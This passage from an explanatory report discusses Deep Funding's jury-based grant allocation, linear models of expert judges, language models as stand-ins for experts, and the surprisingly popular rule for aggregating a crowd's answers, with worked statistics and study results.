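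With at most 98 projects, a correlation of −0.13 is hard to distinguish from zero, and the jurors may well be right that dependence is a poor guide to value. The contestant would have made the same decision if the jurors were wrong. A trader who believes that jurors undervalue such libraries cannot profit from being right while everyone expects the next jury to undervalue them too.

Choosing a more varied jury would do more to reduce shared bias than keeping the jurors' names secret. Yeung and colleagues suggest prioritizing scores on which specialists and generalists agree. This would help with errors that only one group makes, but not with errors shared by everyone who knows enough about Ethereum to be a juror.

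### The $350,000 round

After the trial, the funding platform Gitcoin set aside $350,000 for Deep Funding to distribute in its 24th grants round. The round covers 98 projects and more than 3,600 pieces of software that they depend on. The trial's winning model helped decide which projects could take part by choosing 80 of 201 candidates. People then removed 27 of those and added Deep Funding's own software and the 44 projects carried over from the trial. Jurors would not compare the 121 candidates that the model rejected, so nobody could learn from the round itself whether the model had rejected a valuable project by mistake.

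The same model set the starting prices. When the organizers reported on the round's progress, people had traded only about $1,500, and the two leading projects had weights of 3.3% and 3.1%, compared with 1% each under an equal split. These prices probably reflected the old model much more than any new information from traders. The organizers also acknowledge that the weights depend too much on the amount of money in the automated trading program. If the program has too much money, trades hardly move the prices, and if it has too little, the prices swing wildly.

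Thin trading also weakens the defense against manipulation. The organizers argue that a project that buys its own tokens to raise its share will lose money to better-informed traders. But suppose a project spends $500 to push its weight from 1% to 2%, and nobody pushes it back. Its grant rises by $3,500, so it gains at least $3,000 even if the tokens end up worthless. The organizers' argument holds only if other traders are watching all 98 prices and have enough money to respond. Under Gitcoin's description of the round, an evaluator's judgment can override the market when the organizers suspect manipulation or prices are volatile.

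The organizers planned to settle the market, publish the evaluations and pay the traders after Gitcoin's following round. Until a market settles, model builders can test their models only against the comparisons that are already public. i-anasop's model predicts a project's weight from features such as its age, its size and how many programmers have bookmarked it. When i-anasop left each project out in turn and predicted its weight from the others, the errors added up to 0.477. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so half of that total, about 24%, is the share of money that would go to the wrong projects by the jury's standard, or about $83,000 of the $350,000.

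In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, another contestant, collinsaondongu, describes scoring the projects by hand and then adjusting how unequal the weights were. Each increase in inequality improved the result on the public leaderboard, and the best version gave Solidity 37% of the total weight. This suggests that the jury's weights were far more unequal than the market's, where no project had more than 3.3%. Contestants can learn about the jury this way without learning anything new about the software.

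Other published scores are harder to interpret. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin reports a final score of 0.004 in the trial contest, from a model that deliberately used only the jury's data and the scoring formula, with no outside evidence about the projects. It is hard to judge that score without knowing what equal weights would have scored. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* gives a benchmark for an earlier contest, in which 11 models predicted how Gitcoin would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak benchmark, because equal shares would normally do better, just as a constant 50 did better than most of the predictions of Lesaege's taste.

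### Jurors are still scarce

Niemerg built a new tool, Verdict, to make the jurors' work easier. It gives them a short AI-written summary of each project, the feature users praised most. Many jurors knew only a few of the 98 projects well, and several said the summaries made them more confident about comparing the rest. Verdict also shows jurors an AI model's answer to each comparison, which may influence their own. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant named Anas treated the weights that the tool fills in for software dependencies as the best single predictor of the jury's verdict, reasoning that most jurors would change only a few of them.

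Better software brought in few additional jurors. Niemerg opened Verdict to the public in December 2025, and Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation publicized it. About 50 people logged in over three months, and roughly 20 completed the process. Most of the data came from people an organizer had contacted personally, and the best came from sessions where he sat with a developer or talked them through the process on a call. Niemerg concludes that the main obstacle is motivation.

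When the organizers wrote their report, they had about 200 comparisons between the main projects. The 98 projects form 4,753 possible pairs, and each project appears in only about four of the 200 comparisons on average. A committee of three, including one of the people running the round, keeps only the comparisons with well-argued reasons. Traders are therefore predicting the opinions of a small group of volunteers, filtered by three people whose names are public, which further weakens the argument from secrecy.

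Niemerg proposes that no project should receive money until someone associated with it has served as a juror. This would bring in dozens of knowledgeable people, but every juror would have a financial interest in the result, and nearly all would be tempted to overrate their own project and the kind of work it does. Excluding each juror's comparisons of their own project would remove only part of the problem.

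Niemerg also tried using a language model in place of more jurors, having it imitate the ten who had made the most comparisons. The results were poor. The simulated jurors tended to choose the first project when the tool listed a pair alphabetically, and they favored round ratios such as 5 regardless of how much the projects differed. The human jurors' median answer was also 5, so the simulation may have copied one of their habits without the knowledge behind their choices. Niemerg eventually calculated each answer from an existing set of project weights and instructed the model to depart from the calculated answer less than 10% of the time.

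## Can a model of the expert replace the expert?

Niemerg's simulated jurors were a poor substitute for real ones, but people have long built models of judges, often with better results. A model of the judge is a formula or trained program that reproduces a judge's verdicts from features of each case. According to Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Henry Wallace suggested modeling corn judges in 1923 to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind". When psychologists modeled clinicians and admissions committees, the models were often slightly more accurate than the people they copied.

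### Twenty-nine clinicians and their formulas

The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on how psychotic rather than neurotic they seemed, using only 11 scores per patient from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg also had the patients' actual diagnoses, from seven hospitals and clinics. Clinicians at the time believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern, and that adding them up would miss most of the information.

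For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the weighted sums with the diagnoses.

| | Correlation of ratings with diagnoses | Correlation of models with diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
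| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the psychologist whose ratings they were built from. The gain was small, but it didn't depend on having hundreds of ratings. When Goldberg built the models from ratings of 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they still beat the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so fitting to the true outcomes is better when they are available. Goldberg meant his method for situations where they are missing, as with the quality of Samantha's papers.

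The last row of the table differs from the others because the average of 29 ratings was more accurate than the typical model, and replacing that average with a model of it slightly reduced accuracy. But averaging requires all 29 people to judge every case, which is what an organizer is trying to avoid.

Dawes found a similar result in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon's psychology department. The admissions committee's ratings of students correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that faculty gave the same students a few years later. A model of the committee reached 0.25. The sum of each student's standardized exam scores, college grades and college selectivity reached 0.48. People often cite these numbers, but the committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year. With 23 students the standard error is about 0.2, so the committee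 might have been anywhere from useless to fairly good.

A later review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), covered 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of them. However, many of the tasks were done in laboratories, and the figure for the models was calculated from an equation, not by testing them on new cases.

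In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) compared judges with linear models of those judges, leaving out studies in which judges could learn from feedback. Across 52 tasks and 1,110 models, the models' average gain in accuracy over the judges was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts (95% interval −0.07 to 0.10). They write that the models did better on 42 tasks, but their list of results shows 35 gains, 11 losses and six ties. Replacing an expert with a formula therefore seems to lose little accuracy and may add a bit.

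### Why a copy can beat the original

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. Someone may rate the same patient differently on two days because they are tired, bored or distracted. This noise can only make the ratings less accurate, and a formula has none.

The lens-model equation shows how much this is worth. It compares the linear formula that best predicts the truth with the one that best predicts the judge's verdicts, where both use the same features, or cues.

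- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between verdicts and the truth.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and its best linear prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the world is.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the verdicts and their best linear prediction. It measures how predictable the judge is.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
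- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues can't express.

The equation is

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

To see where it comes from, put the truth and the verdicts on scales with mean 0 and variance 1. Each is then a linear part plus a remainder:

truth = Rₑ × Lₑ + √(1 − Rₑ²) × Uₑ

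verdict = Rₛ × Lₛ + √(1 − Rₛ²) × Uₛ

Here the L's are the two formulas' predictions and the U's are the remainders, all rescaled to variance 1. The correlation between truth and verdict is the average of their product. Least-squares fitting makes each formula's remainder uncorrelated with every cue, so the products of an L and a U average zero. The remaining products are Lₑ × Lₛ, which averages G, and Uₑ × Uₛ, which averages C.

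Replacing the judge with the model means using Lₛ instead of the verdict. The model's accuracy is therefore just G × Rₑ.

Suppose G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.8, Rₛ = 0.75 and C = 0.1. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.60 × 0.66, or 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The model loses the 0.04 that came from the judge's extra knowledge but gains 0.16 by applying the judge's weights every time. With these numbers, C would have to be above 0.40 for the judge to be more accurate than the model.

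These values are close to the averages that Karelaia and Hogarth found (G = 0.81, Rₑ = 0.79, Rₛ = 0.80 and C = 0.05). Goldberg's typical psychologist had a similar Rₛ of 0.77, but the questionnaire predicted the diagnosis much less well, with an Rₑ of 0.46. Consistency helps less when the cues predict the outcome poorly, which is why the gain was only 0.03. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists raised Rₛ to 0.89 before any modeling, so there was little noise left to remove.

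Researchers often call Rₛ "consistency", which is slightly misleading. Suppose Samantha gives a 1 to any paper with a fatal error in its main proof, however good the rest is. Even if she applies this rule perfectly, her Rₛ will be below 1, because a weighted sum can only take off a fixed number of points for the error. If the rule is good, its value shows up in C, and the model doesn't capture it.

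### What happens to the judge's biases

A formula fitted to someone's verdicts removes noise because random errors, which are as likely to raise a verdict as to lower it, tend to cancel out over many cases, but it keeps systematic errors. If Samantha gives papers from famous universities an extra point, the formula will include a weight that gives every such paper that point. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of judges who share a misconception about the evidence will misuse the evidence too.

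This kind of bias lowers G in the equation. Modeling the judge raises Rₛ to 1 but does not change G, so it does not help when a judge is consistently wrong. It is also unsafe to pick judges by how predictable they are, because Rₛ was unrelated to accuracy among Goldberg's psychologists.

Good forecasts of a judge's verdicts could be more accurate than the verdicts themselves, for the same reason that Goldberg's models were more accurate than his psychologists. If a scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards forecasters for predicting Samantha's verdicts, they do best by predicting her average verdict on papers like the one in front of them. This average leaves out the effects of her bad days but includes her fondness for famous universities, so the forecasts would share all her biases.

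### Is it really the judge's expertise?

If a model of the judge succeeds because it captures expert knowledge and applies it consistently, its weights should predict better than weights from another source. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by drawing 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five tasks. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that, for example, better grades always counted in a student's favor. The table gives average correlations with the truth.

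| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

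Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better on all five tasks. Much of the models' success therefore had nothing to do with the judges' particular weights. Almost any consistent weighting works fairly well if each cue's weight has the right sign and the cues tend to correlate positively.

Dawes thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

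This suggests a simpler alternative to forecasting for some uses. An organizer could ask Samantha which features make a paper good, have assistants score every paper on each one, and add up the scores. Dawes says it takes 15 or 20 cases per feature before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights. If Samantha named five features and audited ten papers a round, collecting enough cases would take eight to ten rounds.

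Dawes knew of one published exception to the models' success. Forty-three bank loan officers tried to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the companies, and the models of them were right about 72%. Goldberg then reanalyzed the data, rescaling some very uneven financial ratios before fitting the models, and 72% of the models were now more accurate than the officers they modeled. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the correct answer for 80% of the companies. A small advantage can therefore depend on choices made in building the model.

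A bigger limitation is that most of these experiments gave the judges a short list of numbers, whereas Samantha reads whole papers. Karelaia and Hogarth found that models had less of an advantage when judges had to extract the cues themselves, and that C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts were apparently using information that the researchers hadn't put into the formula.

### Predicting slow answers from fast ones

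In a 2018 study, Evans and colleagues hoped to make up for the shortage of careful judgments by also collecting quick ones. Volunteers had 15 seconds to give a first answer to an estimation question, 60 more seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For political claims, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers hid some of the final answers and used several algorithms to predict them from the remaining data.

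The best algorithm pooled everybody's answers to the same question and fitted a trend over time, without using the question's wording or the person's identity. Its mean squared error was 0.098 on the estimation questions, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50%, and 0.123 on the political claims, compared with 0.137. More elaborate methods, including neural networks meant to learn what kind of question each person was good at, did no better.

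A rough calculation shows why the benchmark that confidently predicted the true answer had errors of 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than predicting 50%. Suppose the volunteers give the right answer a probability of 65% on average, with a variance of 0.11. A prediction's error is then 0.11 plus its squared distance from 65%. Predicting 100% adds 0.35², or about 0.12, for a total of 0.23. Predicting 50% adds 0.15², or about 0.02, for a total of 0.13. Both totals are close to the reported errors, so the volunteers probably did put roughly 65% on the right answer.

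The researchers also tested the scheme with few slow answers, hiding 97% of those the algorithms would otherwise have learned from. The lowest error rose only to 0.112 on the estimation questions and 0.127 on the political claims. But slow answers were often much the same as fast ones, so learning from fast answers was nearly as good as learning from slow ones. The small increase in error would have been good news for organizers if the two kinds of answer had been very different.

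That was one reason Evans and colleagues called their dataset unsuitable. Another was that they couldn't separate differences between people from noise. The typical volunteer answered only five questions of a given type, and the best two-thirds of volunteers might all have been equally skilled. The answers also carried little information, since people were nearly certain on easy questions and close to 50% on hard ones. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, too few for the language models of the time to learn anything from the wording. This matters because an algorithm that relies on other people's answers to the same question can't help with a paper that nobody has read yet.

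In the slides *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), Evans and colleagues report that a benchmark with access to both the facts and people's typical responses beat every algorithm on the political claims. They therefore expected a model with enough knowledge and reasoning ability to improve the predictions.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Current language models can work from the full text of a case, so nobody has to turn it into numbers first. The hedge fund Bridgewater used one to copy decisions that its investors make while reading, such as whether a news article matters to a senior investor or where the boilerplate in an email begins. Its researchers describe the results in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Thinking Machines, 2026).

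Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT matched the investors' labels about half the time when their instructions only stated each of six tasks. Instructions written with the investors' help raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labeled examples. Its accuracy on documents it hadn't trained on rose from 44.8% to 84.7%, at about a fourteenth of the cost per task. They think investors can put only part of their judgment into words, and that a model can learn more of it from examples.

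The improvement is large, but it is hard to say how close the model came to replacing an investor because Bridgewater doesn't report how often two investors give the same label. The model is about as good as a colleague if they agree 86% of the time, but it makes many avoidable mistakes if they agree 99% of the time. Some of the tasks, such as finding boilerplate, also require much less judgment than scoring a research paper.

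*Just Ask the Model* makes this comparison for rating research papers. It uses expert ratings of 60 working papers in economics and social science from The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. GPT-5 Pro received the same rubric and guidelines as the experts. On overall quality, its ranking of the papers agreed with the experts' rankings at least as well as those rankings agreed with each other.

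Results elsewhere are more mixed. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a language model and four experts gave pass-or-fail verdicts on parts of operational plans. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model and two experts scored AI agents on how well they had designed experiments to tell hypotheses apart. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared two models with the human reviewers of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The first row of the table measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The other rows use correlations, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

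| Study | Model with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|
| *MA-Bench* | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.73 |
| *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, GPT-5.1 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The samples are small, and several of these gaps could be due to chance. Still, on some tasks a model's verdict now seems to resemble an expert's about as closely as a second expert's would.

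That is a lower bar than it sounds, because the second expert is noisy too. Across all ICLR submissions, two reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.18. By the square-root rule for noisy verdicts, a forecaster who knew what reviewers in general would think of a paper could reach √0.18, or about 0.42, with a single reviewer. GPT-5.1 did better than another reviewer would, but was well short of that. (The scores are from before the reviewers discussed the papers, so final decisions may be more predictable.)

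The same effect appears in *MA-Bench*, where the model's kappa was 0.40 with individual experts but 0.54 with their majority verdict, since a majority is less noisy than one person. The comparison with the majority also left out 26 items on which the experts split two against two, which were presumably among the hardest.

### Errors that models share

The two AI reviewers of the ICLR papers agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people. Their scores correlated at 0.49. If they shared only a sensitivity to the qualities that human reviewers generally care about, we would expect about 0.17. (After we divide by the 0.42 ceiling, GPT-5.1's correlation with general human opinion is about 0.61 and Claude's is about 0.28, and 0.61 × 0.28 = 0.17.) Apparently the models also share opinions that human reviewers don't hold.

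Other studies have also found that models agree more with each other than with human evaluators. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), models' overall scores for grant proposals had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with the human reviewers' scores. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared 12 models with experts. When choosing the more coherent of two replies, the model that generally came closest to the experts had a kappa of 0.21 with them and 0.76 with another model.

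This limits what an organizer can gain by averaging several models, as Goldberg did with his psychologists. With the grant figures, the average of a very large number of similar models would have a correlation of 0.22/√0.34, or 0.38, with the reviewers, up from 0.22 for a single model. Adding more models would not raise the correlation above 0.38, because averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share.

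Some of the opinions that models share may be right. Reviewers whose agreement is only 0.18 must be missing a lot, and the models' shared opinions could reflect some of what they miss. The grant proposals come from the Swedish records that Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used in 1997 to show that reviewers had rated women's competence below that of equally productive men. A model that predicted those reviewers perfectly would have predicted the discrimination too. When models and experts disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is right.

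### Imitating one particular person

Most of these models were meant to give a good verdict, not to predict what a particular expert would say. Telling a model to act as a particular expert doesn't seem to work very well. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used records from two experts who had labeled the same material separately and then settled on a joint answer. Models played the two experts and simulated their discussion. Even when given both experts' original labels, the models reached the experts' joint answer only about half the time.

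The choice of persona also mattered less than the choice of model. When one model took on different personas, the agreement between its answers, measured by kappa, ranged from roughly 0.68 to 0.90. When different models took on the same persona, kappa ranged from about 0.48 to 0.64. If the personas had captured the experts, agreement should have been higher when different models shared a persona than when one model switched personas.

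A record of the expert's past verdicts probably helps more than a description. ChatGPT predicted Lesaege's taste in films much better on his own account, where it had his ratings, than it did without them. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) is about whose verdicts a model should learn from. Pooling experts' verdicts gives the model more examples of the same standard if the experts all share one and apply it with some noise. But if each expert has their own consistent standard, a pooled model may predict a compromise that nobody holds. The experts in that study didn't share a single scale for scoring business ideas. For Samantha's papers, this is a reason to train on her audits alone, though at ten a round they will accumulate slowly.

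### Unfamiliar and exceptional cases

Models usually do well on new cases that resemble the old ones. Bridgewater's test documents were new, but they belonged to the same six tasks as the training documents. In *MA-Bench*, the model's kappa with the majority was 0.51 on the items that hadn't influenced the final version of its instructions, only slightly below the 0.54 for all items. Neither result is much evidence of how well a model would predict Samantha's judgment of a paper that uses a method she has never judged before.

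Models may be especially weak at recognizing exceptionally good work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR submissions. The models' ratings broadly followed the acceptance decisions. But human reviewers also rated papers chosen for talks higher than those accepted as posters, and none of the models reproduced this difference. The models also used a narrower part of the rating scale than the human reviewers did. Such a model could help an organizer reject weak papers, but an organizer who wants to find the best five in 100 would have the same trouble as the investor whose crowd predicts "no" every time.

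*Beyond Imitation* (2026) offers similar evidence. It compared AI and human reviews from several conferences, and most of the correlations between their scores were lower when accepted and rejected papers were analyzed separately than when they were analyzed together. For one AI system on NeurIPS papers, the correlation was 0.33 overall and roughly zero in one of the two groups. Some drop is inevitable, because papers with the same outcome differ less. But if most of a model's success comes from separating accepted papers from rejected ones, it will be less help with close decisions.

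Experts can improve a model by explaining what to look for, as Dawes would have expected. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested AI systems that judged the sources behind other models' answers. At spotting bad sources, a system with expert guidance had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts' consensus, while two systems without it had 0.30 and 0.03. The guided system was also the best at rating the overall quality of an answer's sourcing, but its correlation with the experts was only 0.37. A rule for recognizing a bad source seems much easier to pass on than a sense of how much each bad source matters.

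### Where to spend the expert's time

Models are cheap but only partly reliable, so several researchers use them to decide which cases an expert should look at. Bridgewater bought labels for documents from people who weren't investors, and many of the labels were wrong. Its researchers trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the documents where the model and the label disagreed. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* proposes sending experts the cases on which different models disagree.

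This is a sensible way to find errors, but it misses errors that are shared. If the hired labelers consistently treat small stock listings as important, a model trained on their labels will probably do the same, and no investor will see those articles. Language models also agree with each other for reasons that experts don't share, so their agreement is weak evidence that an expert would agree.

Auditing a few of the undisputed cases at random would show how common such errors are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are undisputed and the expert checks 50 of those at random. If 10% of the 900 are wrong, the expert will find five errors on average and has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If the expert finds none, the true error rate is probably below about 6%. The organizer could then leave most of the undisputed cases to the model and save the rest of the expert's time for the disputed ones.

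## What do people's predictions of each other's answers reveal?

Averaging many opinions doesn't remove an error that most of the group shares, and the answers alone don't reveal it. Also asking each person to predict what everyone else will say sometimes helps. Comparing these predictions with the actual answers can show when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't, even if the organizer has no correct answer to check against.

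*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a simple rule for choosing among a crowd's answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts the share of others who will give the same one. This prediction about other people's answers is called a meta-prediction. The rule selects the surprisingly popular answer, the one more people give than predicted.

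Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% of people say yes and expect 80% to say the same. The other 35% know about Harrisburg. They also realize that most people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

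0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%

Only 65% say yes, fewer than people predicted. The correct answer, "no", gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 23.5%, so it is surprisingly popular.

The rule doesn't always favor the minority. Prelec and colleagues also asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Most people said yes, and the share who did was larger than people had predicted, so the rule selected the majority's answer.

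### Why the surprisingly popular answer should be correct

The proof is short for questions with two possible answers. It assumes that people start with the same background knowledge and that each receives private evidence, which is independent of everyone else's given the true answer. It also assumes that people know how likely each kind of evidence is under either answer, that they vote honestly for the answer they think more likely, and that each answer gets some votes.

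Let T be the correct answer, t the share of people who vote for T when T is true, and f the share who would vote for T if it were false.

The first step is to show that t is larger than f. Let π be the probability that everyone gives T before seeing private evidence, and x the probability that T is true given that a randomly chosen person votes for it. People vote for T only if their evidence puts it above 50%, and vote against it only if their evidence puts it below 50%. Since π is an average over both groups, x must be higher than π. Bayes' rule gives

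t / f = [x / (1 − x)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

which is greater than 1 because x is greater than π.

Next, consider somebody who has seen their evidence and gives T a probability of q. They expect a share t to vote for T if it is true and a share f if it isn't, so their prediction is

q × t + (1 − q) × f = t − (1 − q) × (t − f)

Let t be the share of a large crowd that votes for the correct answer. Each person predicts a share below t unless they are certain of the truth, so the average prediction is below t as long as anyone has doubts. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average.

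The Philadelphia numbers fit this model. Suppose everyone knows that about 91% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would if it weren't. A yes voter who is 57% sure then predicts 0.57 × 91% + 0.43 × 65%, or about 80%. A no voter who thinks there is a 19% chance that Philadelphia is the capital predicts about 70%. Every prediction falls between 65% and 91%, so the actual yes vote of 65% is lower than people predicted.

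People don't need to do this calculation exactly. If each person predicted only the vote they would expect if their own answer were right, the average prediction would be about 82%, and "no" would still win. Prelec and colleagues also consider people who find the second question too hard and predict an even split, which brings the result closer to an ordinary majority vote. In the Philadelphia example, the rule would switch to the wrong answer if more than about 43% of people in each group predicted an even split.

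People seem to use their own answers as evidence about others. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, describe a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed, and they expected 61% of other students to agree, while those who refused expected only 30% to agree. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, but Dawes pointed out that it can be rational to treat oneself as a sample of one.

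The same study shows that the rule selects an answer even when no correct answer exists. The average prediction was about 45%, so wearing the sign was surprisingly popular, but the question of whether to wear it has no correct answer.

### Why confidence is not enough

An obvious alternative is to ask people how sure they are and give confident people more weight. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational people. They construct versions of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions with identical votes and confidence but different correct answers:

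| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

A method that uses only the first three rows has to give both questions the same answer, so it gets one wrong. The predictions differ because people expect different votes in the hypothetical world where the correct answer is reversed. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would say yes, but if Columbia weren't the capital, only 17% would.

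### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items. In three studies, groups of 32 to 51 people, mostly students, judged 50 statements of the form "X is the capital of Y", where X was always the state's largest city. In another, 39 online workers answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged from photographs whether each of 80 skin lesions was benign or malignant; biopsies had already established the correct answers. Twenty art professionals and 20 graduate students judged whether each of 90 modern artworks was worth more than $30,000.

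Across all the items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where people had also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance. (The paper says these comparisons cover 290 items, although the three studies that measured confidence add up to only 210.)

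The rule helped much more on some questions than on others, cutting errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia. The capitals test was close to ideal for the rule, because people make the same mistake in state after state by assuming the largest city is the capital. The researchers had also chosen the trivia so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. Majorities are probably right more often on an ordinary set of questions, so the rule would have fewer errors to correct.

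The art results are more relevant to picking the best papers from a large pile. Everyone knows that expensive artworks are rare, so people who don't recognize a work tend to guess that it is cheap. Each guess is sensible, but a vote counts the same common knowledge once per person. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but the majority vote was "expensive" only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

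A crowd that predicts "no investment" for every startup makes the same kind of mistake, and so might reviewers who know that most papers are mediocre. If 30% of reviewers call a paper outstanding when people expected only 10% to, it may deserve a closer look even though most reviewers disagree. But these experiments didn't test the rule on research papers, and an artwork's price is much easier to check than a paper's quality.

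McCoy and Prelec later built a statistical model on the same idea. It gives a probability for each answer instead of only picking one, allows for noise in people's predictions, and can estimate each person's expertise when they answer several questions. It performed well against other statistical models on data from seven studies.

### Predicting games and elections

The rule has been less successful at predicting future events. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. Students predicted 216 football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US elections, and basketball fans and some sport psychology students predicted 465 games. The first two studies used knowledge quizzes to identify the experts. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

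| Group | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| Football, high quiz scores | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| Elections, high quiz scores | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| Basketball, everyone | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

The surprisingly popular rule came first in all three knowledgeable groups, but it beat the next-best method by one football game, three elections and 6.5 basketball games (a tie counts as half). Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They also describe an earlier study of the 2017 football season, in which the rule did worse than a simple majority even among people who considered themselves extremely knowledgeable. The website FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts beat the rule in all three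 newer studies and were correct 62.0%, 86.4% and 68.2% of the time.

The difference from state capitals makes sense because some people know for certain that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital, and know that others don't, while nobody knows who will win on Sunday. A well-informed fan may have better odds than a casual one, but people's predictions of each other's answers have less hidden knowledge to reveal. Forecasting what Samantha will conclude is somewhere in between. A forecaster may have found a fatal error that others missed in a paper, or may only have a general sense of her taste.

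### Recovering a ranking

Samantha's committee wants a ranking more than a series of yes-or-no answers. Four papers can be ranked in 24 ways, and few people could predict what percentage of the crowd will choose each one. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, ask for simpler predictions, such as which item most people will put first or which order will be the most common. They then compare the items two at a time.

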